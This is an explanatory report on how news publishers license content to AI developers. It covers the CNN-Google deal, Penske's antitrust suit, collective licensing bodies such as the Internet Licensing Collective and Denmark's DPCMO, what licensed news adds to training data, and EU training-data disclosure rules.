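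Media companies report losing between 20 percent and nearly half of their web traffic over the previous year and a half, and they attribute the decline to AI-powered search, according to *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (Sicurella, 2026). They can measure the decline more reliably than its cause, since readers were also moving to social media and video.

CNN's agreement with Google shows how the two motives combine. On 15 October 2026, the companies announced a multiyear deal under which Google pays CNN for expanded rights to its content. Sam Fenix, CNN's head of strategic partnerships, said that Google's AI had changed how people discover information and that Google's tools would now help CNN find and engage audiences (Keys, 2026, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*).

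CNN and Google did not disclose the price or say which products would use CNN's journalism. Keys writes that Google will be able to train its AI tools on it. CNN's quoted statement refers only to "enhanced content rights enabling experimental features in Google products", which could include training but doesn't confirm it. The agreement is part of the pilot programme that Google began in December 2025. CNN was willing to sue Perplexity, but losing Perplexity's readers would harm it much less than losing Google's.

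### Penske v. Google and the regulators

Penske Media sued Google over this problem in September 2025. CJR notes that most publishers that have sued AI companies allege copyright infringement, while Penske's case is based on antitrust law. Penske argues that Google abuses its search monopoly by requiring publishers to supply articles for AI summaries if they want to appear in ordinary results. It says AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of Google searches that returned links to its sites, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024.

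Google called the claims "meritless". Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said that AI Overviews made search more helpful and sent visitors to a wider variety of sites. Penske could still lose traffic even if that is true, because more clicks for small sites don't help Penske titles such as Rolling Stone.

Even if fair use allowed Google to summarise an article without permission, Penske could still argue under antitrust law that Google may not use its control of search to stop publishers from withholding the article. A federal judge's 2024 ruling that Google held an illegal monopoly in search gives Penske an important advantage, but Penske still has to show that Google used that power unlawfully here. Google can answer that summaries improve its search engine and that it has no duty to provide the old version.

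The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose special rules on Google's search business. In January 2026 the regulator proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. Google responded that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of only the AI features in search.

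The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and its chatbot-style AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search. If it finds that Google broke EU competition rules, the Commission can fine the company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide revenue and order it to change its conduct.

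In June 2026 Brookings still described publishers as having no way to opt out of Google's summaries without harming their search visibility. A separate opt-out would let them withhold articles from the summaries and bargain over the price, as they already can with OpenAI or Anthropic. But if only a few publishers opted out, Google could still summarize widely reported news, such as a minister's resignation, from the others' articles. Those few would lose their links in the summary, and readers would still have little reason to scroll down to the ordinary results.

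## Which publishers get deals, and collective licensing

Most of the news publishers that have sold content to AI developers are large companies, and many have sold it several times. Condé Nast signed with OpenAI in 2024 and Amazon in 2025, and it now has a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). People Inc. has contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The number of deals is therefore growing faster than the number of publishers that get paid. In December 2025, CJR wrote that the vast majority of news publishers could afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit.

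### One publisher per country?

Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signed a few more. OpenAI's known news partners fit that description in some countries but not others.

| Publisher's home country | OpenAI's known news partners |
|---|---|
| United States | AP, The Atlantic, Axios, Condé Nast, Hearst, News Corp, People Inc., Time, Vox Media, The Washington Post |
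| United Kingdom | Financial Times, Future, The Guardian |
| France | Le Monde, Le Figaro, LVMH's media division |
| Brazil | Folha |
| Germany | Axel Springer |
| Italy | GEDI |
| Norway | Schibsted, including its Swedish newspapers |
| Spain | Prisa Media |

In five of the eight countries, OpenAI has only one partner. France also had only one until November 2026, so Chinnappa's description was more accurate when he gave it. The description never fitted the United States or Britain, which together have 13 of the 21 partners. One likely reason is that American publishers can threaten OpenAI with very large damages. OpenAI also doesn't always choose the largest publisher. In Italy it signed GEDI, whose newspaper La Repubblica sells fewer copies than Corriere della Sera.

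None of the 21 partners has its headquarters in Asia or Africa. When several Indian publishers asked to join a lawsuit against OpenAI in January 2025, they complained that the company had signed news partners in other countries but none in India, according to Tobitt. Other developers do have partners in Asia. Perplexity signed two Japanese publishers in 2024, and Google's pilot includes Kompas in Indonesia and The Times of India, as well as Infobae in Argentina.

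Local newspapers mostly get deals through their owners. Perplexity's contract with Gannett, now USA Today Co., covers more than 200 local titles, and OpenAI's contract with Hearst covers about 40 newspapers. An independent newspaper the same size as one of Gannett's would have to negotiate for itself. Some regional newsrooms have instead received grants to help them adopt AI, which are not payments for their articles. OpenAI and Microsoft gave $10 million to the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, which first paid for five American newsrooms to each hire someone to work on AI projects for two years.

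### Why developers pass over small outlets

Negotiating a contract takes lawyers and staff time, even if the publisher is tiny. Suppose this costs each side $30,000. That hardly matters in a $10 million deal. But if a town newspaper's articles are worth $5,000 a year to the developer, a five-year contract is worth $25,000, which is less than either side would spend negotiating it.

Small outlets also pose little legal threat. The New York Times spent more on its AI lawsuits in 2025 than many local newspapers earn in a year. Copyright owners who haven't registered their articles generally can't claim statutory damages, although since 2024 the US Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates in one application. Two small American sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for removing copyright information from their articles. A judge dismissed the case in November 2024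 because the sites hadn't shown that the removal had harmed them.

A developer can often replace a small outlet's articles, since another outlet has usually reported the same facts. Even a very large collection of text may not attract an offer if it is free to read online. The British parenting site Mumsnet asked OpenAI to license its more than six billion words of discussion. Mumsnet's founder, Justine Roberts, said OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that were hard to get online.

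### How separate deals weaken publishers

As with blocking crawlers, publishers would gain the most by negotiating together, but each can gain by leaving the group and signing first. An invented example with three newspapers shows why.

In a hypothetical market, newspapers A, B and C all cover the national budget, and an AI developer can't get their reports without a licence. The developer would earn $12 million a year from a chatbot that answers questions about the budget, and it needs reports from only one of the newspapers. Once the chatbot can answer these questions, each newspaper loses $1 million a year as readers leave, including the two that didn't sign a deal.

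If the newspapers negotiate as one, the developer must license all three or none. The newspapers will refuse anything below $3 million, their combined loss, and the developer will refuse anything above $12 million. If the two sides meet halfway, the price is $7.5 million, or $2.5 million for each newspaper. Each loses $1 million in readers, so it ends up $1.5 million better off.

The developer can save money by offering A $3 million to sign alone. A would be $2 million better off, more than it would gain from the joint deal. B and C would then have nothing the developer needs, and each would lose $1 million.

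B and C can foresee this, so they also want to sign first. If the developer lets all three compete, the price collapses. A newspaper that expects a rival to sign expects to lose its readers either way, so it is better off accepting $200,000 than nothing.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All three sign jointly for $7.5 million | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million | +$4.5 million |
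| A signs alone for $3 million | +$2 million | −$1 million | −$1 million | +$9 million |
| All three compete and A sells for $200,000 | −$0.8 million | −$1 million | −$1 million | +$11.8 million |

Real newspapers are less interchangeable than these three. The problem is most severe for widely reported news and mildest for exclusive investigations, expert analysis and fast data such as AP's vote counts. The example also assumes the developer needs permission to copy articles. If fair use covers the copying, even a united group can withhold only material that it can put behind a paywall or block crawlers from reaching.

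At least one real attempt at a coalition has failed in a similar way. IAC, the parent company of Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), tried to unite publishers to bargain over AI licences. The effort collapsed because of "conflicting business incentives within the industry", according to an Axios report cited by CJR. Dotdash Meredith then signed its own contract with OpenAI. The media writer Kari McMahon has argued that publishers' hasty deals could also make it harder to agree on industry-wide licensing standards, CJR reports.

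A reset clause like AP's makes signing early even more attractive, because it gives a publisher less reason to wait for a better price.

### How competition law limits joint bargaining

The three newspapers could try to solve their problem by agreeing not to sell below a certain price. In the United States, that agreement would probably be illegal. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, price-fixing by competitors is generally illegal even without proof that it harmed anyone, and a joint refusal to sell can be too. European Union law has a similar ban. These rules protect buyers from cartels, even buyers far larger than the sellers.

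Music licensing shows a partial way around the ban. The American societies ASCAP and BMI sell blanket licences, which let a radio station play any song in their catalogues for one fee. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that such a licence isn't automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no songwriter could offer the same product alone. Both societies operate under court settlements that date from 1941. Songwriters keep the right to license their music directly, and a federal judge can set the fee if a society and a buyer can't agree.

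A news collective could copy this design, but the terms that help make a blanket licence lawful also weaken the collective's bargaining power. If members can sell separately, a developer can still approach the most valuable ones and ignore the rest.

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in Congress in 2018, would have let publishers bargain jointly with the largest platforms for a limited period. A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill was about search and social media, so publishers would probably want a new one to mention AI explicitly.

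Publishers can cooperate more safely on technical standards and model contracts, as long as each still sets its own price. Industry groups have developed both.

### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is a standard format websites can use to state their terms for AI companies. Its founders are Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format that websites use to distribute updates, and Doug Leeds, the former chief executive of the search engine Ask.com.

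A robots.txt file can tell a crawler whether to visit a page, but it wasn't designed to set conditions on how the text is used afterwards. RSL adds those conditions. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the RSL Collective's January 2026 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, explains that a site can set different terms for different uses, users and countries. A newspaper could allow search engines to list its articles, charge for AI summaries, forbid training and let universities use everything for free. The RSL Collective (2025) offers sites a way to stay in ordinary search results while refusing AI search, the choice publishers have wanted from Google.

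A developer can ignore an RSL file just as it can ignore robots.txt. But Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai support RSL, and they could make it more effective by blocking crawlers that don't accept a site's terms.

The second part of RSL is a collecting body, the RSL Collective, which compares itself to ASCAP and BMI. A publisher can state in its RSL file that it wants to join. The collective then offers AI companies one licence for all its members' content, although members can withdraw specific content or decline specific buyers. A developer can license content from thousands of websites through one negotiation, and a small outlet doesn't need its own lawyers.

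### The Yahoo licence

The RSL Collective got its first buyer on 12 November 2026, when Yahoo agreed to pay for content used by its AI search engine, Scout. The collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) at the same time. The ILC is a nonprofit led by publishers and claimed more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms in its launch statement, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The Reuters Institute had earlier reported about 1,500 members.

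Yahoo pays a blanket fee that rises with "demand-side revenue" (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Leeds, who is still with the organisation, wouldn't say how much Yahoo is paying, and neither side has announced what publishers have received.

The ILC divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. For example, content used only to check a fact may earn less than detailed election results that the product displays and credits to AP (quoted in Deck, 2026).

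Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yahoo's fee provides $100,000 for publishers in one month, and the rules give three points for a displayed, credited use and one point for a fact check. A newspaper with 2,000 displayed uses and 1,000 fact checks gets 7,000 points. If all members together have 1.4 million points, the newspaper receives 0.5 percent of the money, or $500. A collective can suit a small outlet because a contract worth $500 a month would barely be worth negotiating alone, while a share of a licence negotiated by someone else brings in money for almost no work.

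Leeds told Digiday that linking the fee to revenue also helps new AI companies, which pay little until they earn more. He criticised "black-box" payment experiments and promised transparent rules. Publishers can judge that promise better once they have compared their payments with their own records.

Yahoo's decision to become the first buyer is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google will follow, because Yahoo helped develop the RSL standard, has an employee on the committee that directs it, and supports it as a publisher. OpenAI and Google already have contracts with many of the publishers they most want, and they may see little benefit in paying for 3,000 more.

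A much more optimistic estimate came out on the same day as the licence. Mather Economics, a consulting firm that analyses publishers' businesses, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue, Guaglione reports. On revenue of $10 billion, that would be $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Mather used OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and its own economic model to estimate what content might be worth under certain assumptions, not what either company has offered.

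### SPUR and the News/Media Alliance

The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026 to develop shared technical standards and a framework for licensing. SPUR doesn't sell licences, and its members remain free to make their own deals.

More than 40 members joined SPUR that October, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). That brought the total to more than 80 members in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*). Blog Preston, an independent site that covers one English city, also joined (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*).

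One of SPUR's projects is a standard for reporting how AI systems use articles. With a common format, publishers could compare developers, and a small outlet could ask for the same report that The New York Times gets. Seven publisher groups backed the standard in October 2026 and asked the EU and Canada to commit to monitoring AI use of news at a summit in Montreal, according to *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026). But a reporting standard doesn't stop one member from undercutting another, so SPUR doesn't solve the problem of newspapers A, B and C.

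The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association with about 2,200 members, negotiates agreements that each member can choose to join. Its first, in March 2025, was with ProRata. In March 2026 it added one with Bria, which is best known for AI image generation and is developing a product based on publishers' articles. Tobitt reports that Bria will pay publishers according to how often its business customers' systems use their content.

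These agreements save small publishers most of the cost of negotiating, but neither buyer has anything like ChatGPT's audience. ProRata has turned to supplying search tools for publishers' own websites, but a publisher can agree to sell through ProRata and still earn very little. The Reuters Institute reports that ProRata has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, of which just over 150 have installed the tool.

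| Organisation | What it does | Size | Buyers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Licensing Collective (formerly RSL Collective) | Sells one licence for members' content | More than 3,000 brands, owners and platforms | Yahoo |
| SPUR | Develops standards but sells nothing | More than 80 members | Members make their own deals |
| News/Media Alliance | Negotiates agreements that members may join | About 2,200 members | ProRata, Bria |
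| DPCMO (Denmark) | Bargains for the national news industry | Almost all Danish news publishers | Five search engines, ProRata |

### The Danish dispute

Denmark has come closest to preventing publishers from negotiating separately. Since 2021, the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) has represented almost the whole national news industry, including the public broadcaster, so a developer that wants to license Danish journalism can't make a deal with one newspaper and ignore the others.

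This approach has produced some agreements. Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant have interim licences to show extracts in search results, although DPCMO and Google still disagree about the final price. ProRata has agreed to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content.

OpenAI hasn't signed, and DPCMO says the company declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to join talks with a mediator appointed by the Danish government. In February 2026 DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. It accuses OpenAI of training on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024, and says publishers had no legal means of opting out until at least the summer of 2023. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on the articles but won't pay.

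The dispute suggests that bargaining together may not be enough to get a deal. Denmark has only about six million people, so OpenAI may be willing to do without licensed Danish news, and it can't lose access to articles it has already copied. Market size can't be the whole explanation, though, since OpenAI signed Schibsted, which publishes in Norwegian and Swedish. OpenAI may prefer one large partner in a small market to paying an entire industry. This is only one comparison, and a win in court could still get Danish publishers a better price than Schibsted's.

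### What governments could require

Denmark's mediator could invite OpenAI to talk but couldn't make it attend. A bargaining code gives the government more power. Under Australia's 2021 code, ministers can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If talks fail, each side proposes a price and an arbitrator chooses one, which discourages extreme demands. Google and Meta signed deals without being designated, but in 2024 Meta said it wouldn't renew them. The government then announced plans to charge large platforms that don't pay publishers.

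After Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Both countries wrote their codes for search and social media. If the codes were extended to chatbots, a developer could likewise stop retrieving local news, leaving publishers without payment and users with worse answers.

Under a compulsory licence, developers may use works without asking but must pay a rate set by law or by an official body. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed one for AI training. Developers would pay royalties based on their revenue to a central organisation, and copyright owners couldn't opt out. The scheme would include small outlets that no developer would approach, but publishers would lose the power to refuse, their main bargaining tool. In October 2025 Australia rejected a copyright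 exception that would have let developers train AI on works without paying, and asked an advisory group to consider a paid collective licence.

Nordic countries have long used a milder version called extended collective licensing. An organization that represents many copyright owners in a field can also license works by non-members, unless those owners opt out. This gives developers nearly complete coverage while still allowing publishers to refuse.

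The White House prefers voluntary deals. In March 2026 it recommended that courts decide whether training is fair use and that Congress explore voluntary licensing, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. They also describe a Senate bill that would make developers liable for training on works without explicit consent. Members of the European Parliament have pushed for a legal presumption against developers that train without paying. A developer could rebut it by being transparent about the works it used. The presumption would strengthen publishers' claims but would not set a price.

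Critics of mandatory payment worry that it would protect the largest AI companies from competition. OpenAI could afford a fixed fee of $10 million that would bankrupt a start-up. Basing the fee on revenue would largely address this concern, since a start-up with $1 million in revenue would pay only $50,000 at a rate of 5 percent. But a small developer would still have to record how it uses millions of articles.

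A compulsory licence could also reward the wrong publishers. Paying by the article or word would favour sites that publish hundreds of AI-written stories a day. Paying for use, as in the ILC's rules, avoids that problem but favours popular subjects and publishers that already have a large audience. A government could reserve part of the money for local or investigative reporting, but officials would have to decide who qualifies, and journalists may see that as a threat to their independence.

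Whatever formula a government chose, publishers might keep the money, as they do in most private data deals. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that a University of Amsterdam paper makes a similar objection to licensing under EU law. The paper examines levies on AI companies and rights to payment that authors would keep after transferring their copyright. Both could pay reporters directly, but publishers would probably resist sharing income they now control.

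## What the deals change in training data

A licence to train on a newspaper's archive may give an AI developer little text it doesn't already have. Developers copied much of the web before publishers began blocking them, and even a large archive is a tiny share of what a leading model trains on. Licensed news probably matters more in languages with little other good text, and where reliable outlets block crawlers.

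### From a web crawl to a training set

Most training text comes from web pages, which developers collect with their own crawlers or take from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered pages since 2008. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

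Raw web pages are mostly unusable, so software strips out menus and page code, discards text that fails quality tests and removes duplicates. If 200 websites published the same news agency story, the software may keep only one copy. The developer then decides how much text to draw from each source, which is called weighting.

Quality tests can remove most of the text a developer crawls from the web. To make a dataset called FineWeb-Edu, the company Hugging Face had a language model score about half a million snippets of web text for educational value, from 0 to 5. It trained a simpler program to imitate those scores, ran it on a larger dataset called FineWeb, and kept the text that scored at least 3, which was less than a tenth of the total. A short report of a burglary might well score below 3, so a developer can crawl a newspaper and still train on little of it.

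Publishers can deliver licensed articles directly, as clean text with dates and headlines, so the developer doesn't have to crawl for them. The developer can also exempt these articles from its quality tests or give them extra weight in training. It still has to check for duplicates, because its crawled data may already include the same articles.

News can also get into training data by accident. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. If a developer trains on its users' conversations without filtering them, the training data can include passages from those pages. A publisher that sells only retrieval rights would need a contract that covers this kind of reuse.

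### Articles the developer already has

News sites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers only after August 2023, when OpenAI explained how to refuse GPTBot. Common Crawl follows a site's rules at the time of each visit and keeps what it collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20 percent of the text in the FineWeb-Edu dataset collected before 2024 came from sites that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Licensing articles that have already been collected this way changes their legal status more than the contents of the training set.

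Some developers delete the old copies instead. The team that built Apertus, an open Swiss model, removed from every past crawl the text of sites that now block at least one of a list of AI crawlers (*Apertus*, 2025). But such deletion is voluntary, and a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to do it.

A contract adds new text when it covers printed archives that were never online or articles published since the outlet blocked crawlers. Paywalled stories may also be new, but some may already have been collected. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, cites a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had ignored paywalls.

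New articles also accumulate slowly. At 2,300 stories a day, Agence France-Presse would need almost 12 years to produce ten million.

### How much text an archive adds

If a publisher licensed ten million articles averaging 800 words, the archive would contain about ten billion tokens. That would be about 0.07 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

The archive's influence can be larger than its share of the training data, because developers can train on good text several times while using the rest once. They can also save the archive for the last stage of training, when they often use their best material.

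| Licensed news | Times used | Tokens seen in training | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One archive | 1 | 10 billion | 0.07% |
| One archive | 4 | 40 billion | 0.27% |
| Ten archives | 1 | 100 billion | 0.7% |
| Ten archives | 4 | 400 billion | 2.6% |

Each further pass over the same text teaches the model less and makes it more likely to memorise whole passages, which publishers complain about in court.

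News as a whole makes up a much larger share of training data than any one news archive. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed 1,158 news publishers from a version of FineWeb-Edu that already excluded sites that block AI crawlers. This cut the remaining text by about 4 percent. The full share of news must be higher, since many of the largest newspapers had already been excluded. According to the News/Media Alliance, news and digital media rank third among source categories in C4, an older dataset that Google made from Common Crawl, and half of its ten largest sites are news outlets.

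The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) found that publishers' content makes up a larger share of popular curated datasets than of Common Crawl, by a factor of between 5 and almost 100. The Alliance presented this as evidence that developers find journalism especially valuable.

The factor of 100 compares the share of news in a curated dataset with its share in Common Crawl, so news may still be a small part of the curated dataset. If publishers supplied 0.05 percent of Common Crawl and 5 percent of a curated dataset, for example, the factor would be 100. Common Crawl is also full of spam and repeated text, so an ordinary quality filter can raise the share of news even if developers don't favour it. The Alliance, which wants developers to pay its members, analysed a sample of datasets that it believed developers used. Fortune (2023) noted that the Alliance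 couldn't be certain, because many developers don't disclose their data. The finding supports the view that news makes up a far larger share of curated datasets than of the raw web, but it doesn't establish how much news was in GPT-4's training data or how much worse GPT-4 would have been without it.

### Experiments that add or remove news

Fan and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. The first drew on all of FineWeb-Edu. The second left out sites that block AI crawlers, which made up about 8 percent of the text. The third left out those sites and 1,158 news publishers.

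The three models did about equally well on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with average scores of 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 percent. Removing the news publishers from the training data didn't hurt performance on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where news should help most.

Republished articles probably explain part of this result. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.35 percent of the full dataset and 0.27 percent of the dataset without the Times and the other blocking sites. Many of the remaining matches were copies of Times articles on other sites. A newspaper's articles can therefore end up in training data even if it blocks every crawler, and a developer that refuses to license them loses less than the newspaper might expect.

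The experiment did find some possible losses. The models trained without blocked sites did worse on false statements written to mislead language models and on facts from tables and lists. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspapers help with the false statements. They also report a loss of knowledge specific to the Times, but the evidence is weak. On 1,000 questions drawn from Times articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9 percent right and the one trained without blocked sites got 27.5 percent, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be chance. Another version, trained on the blocked sites only in the last tenth of its training, got 26.9 percent, which was lower than the score of the model trained without them.

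These models are also tiny by current standards. Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, scored 36.4 percent on the same questions. Larger models can retain more detail, so they might lose more if trained without news.

Medical publishers seem to have more useful training data to sell than news publishers. When Fan and colleagues added blocked medical sites late in training to a model that used far more text, its score on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent. Its score on questions about Reuters articles fell from 65.1 to 64.6 percent after they added blocked news sites.

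The result for newspapers was better in a Norwegian experiment. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a base model trained without publishers' protected books and newspapers, and versions of it trained further on different kinds of protected text. The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions about Norway.

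| Text added to the base model | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

The kind of text clearly matters, because the model trained on fiction got the same number of extra training steps as the one trained on newspapers and became slightly worse. Part of the newspaper model's improvement could still come from the extra training, since the base model was trained for fewer steps.

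The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training a model from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more adds little, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar Norwegian material.

News probably helped more in Norway because there was less other text to replace it. Newspapers supplied about 11 percent of the words in the largest Norwegian dataset, compared with 0.07 percent in the English example above. For a model trained mainly on text in a small language, a national newspaper group could be one of the best sources available. But a leading developer already has a strong model and trillions of words in other languages, so its situation is closer to the Mistral test. OpenAI's contract with Schibsted may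 improve its models' Norwegian somewhat, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a 6 percent gain.

After seeing the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the licence agreements that had let researchers share the text freely. The team had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text before it could release its models, and the released versions performed about as well as the originals.

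### When reliable outlets block crawlers

Fan and colleagues removed every news publisher on their list, but in practice each publisher decides for itself whether to block AI crawlers, and the more reliable ones do so far more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of thousands of news sites, using credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Sixty percent of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. In September 2023 the figures were 23 percent and 4.6 percent.

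Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in September 2025, using ratings from the same website. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed by 55.4 percent of outlets with high factual accuracy, 8.4 percent of those with mixed accuracy and 3.7 percent of those with low accuracy.

As a hypothetical example of the effect on new crawls, suppose 100 reliable and 100 unreliable outlets publish equal amounts of text. If 55 of the reliable outlets and 4 of the unreliable ones block a crawler, it can collect text from 45 reliable outlets and 96 unreliable ones. Reliable outlets' share of the text falls from 50 to 32 percent. If the developer then signs deals with five of the reliable outlets that blocked it, that share rises only to 34 percent.

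Each deal also helps only the developer that pays for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. A start-up that obeys robots.txt and can't afford licences gets the worst mix of training data.

The real effect is probably smaller than in the example. Developers still have their old copies of reliable outlets, and they can exclude sites known for falsehoods. Sites can also block crawlers by rejecting their requests, and reputable and misinformation sites differ less in this than in their robots.txt files. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites rejected them. For an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent,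 a wider gap but still much narrower than in the robots.txt files.

Evidence from the datasets is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that outlets with high factual accuracy supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's text in its 2020 release and 0.26 percent in 2025. That period starts three years before most of the blocking, so other changes to the web or to Common Crawl may be responsible. They also found that FineWeb's educational quality had risen slightly.

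Neither study of robots.txt trained a model on the changed data mix. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who found weaker resistance to false statements in one small model.

### Languages, countries and politics

Licensing adds text from the countries where developers sign deals. OpenAI has signed deals in Europe and the Americas, so its partners' archives will add far more about London than about Lagos. A model's knowledge of African politics still depends on what the developer can crawl, which may include more foreign coverage than local reporting.

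Blocking also affects languages unevenly. When the Apertus team removed sites that refuse AI crawlers, it lost more text in English than in other languages, but English still had by far the most text left. A deal with an English-language newspaper may therefore restore more lost text but improve the model less than a deal with a newspaper in a language that has less text.

The political pattern in blocking depends on how researchers classify outlets. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, 58 percent of neutral outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,000 websites, including many that aren't news outlets, by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. On each side, about 7 percent of sites with strongly partisan audiences refused GPTBot, compared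 with 18.5 percent of sites with mixed audiences. Both measures suggest that moderate sites block GPTBot more often than partisan ones, but the difference between left and right is much less certain.

Partisan text could teach a model different associations. In the latest FineWeb release, strongly right-leaning sites paired "immigrant" with "illegal" unusually often, and strongly left-leaning sites paired it with "detention". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that partisan sites' share of FineWeb had grown, but the size of the increase is less believable than its direction because they report 12 percent in one place and roughly 44 to 55 percent in another, for slightly different periods.

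A deal with a moderate newspaper that blocks crawlers probably improves the political balance of training data more than a deal with a partisan site that developers can already copy for free. Nobody outside the companies can check whether this has happened.

### What developers disclose

Leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much licensed news a model was trained on, how often the developer repeated it in training, or whether the developer already had the articles. Comparing models released before and after a deal doesn't help much, because developers change many other things between versions.

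The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template introduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models and the EU could enforce it from August 2026, while older models have until August 2027, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

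Even a complete summary of training data would reveal little about news deals. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped. For licensed content, however, they mainly have to state whether they have any. Maynard, who compiles the summaries on a personal website, points out that they give the total amount of text in very broad bands and don't give each source's share. OpenAI can comply without naming News Corp or giving the size of News Corp's archive.

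In March 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not issued summaries that followed the template. Many summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Apertus an A and an A+. In August the lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so publishers couldn't check whether their articles were included.

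The summaries confirm that some developers train on licensed material. Maynard's comparison in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* shows that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report licensed data, while Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 do not. The licensed data could be news, photographs or computer code. The developers with the best grades tend to rely on public datasets, which are easier to describe and involve no confidential contracts.

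OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, applies to that model and all later releases in its lifecycle. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether articles from a partner that signed a deal in November, such as Le Figaro, were used to train a later version.

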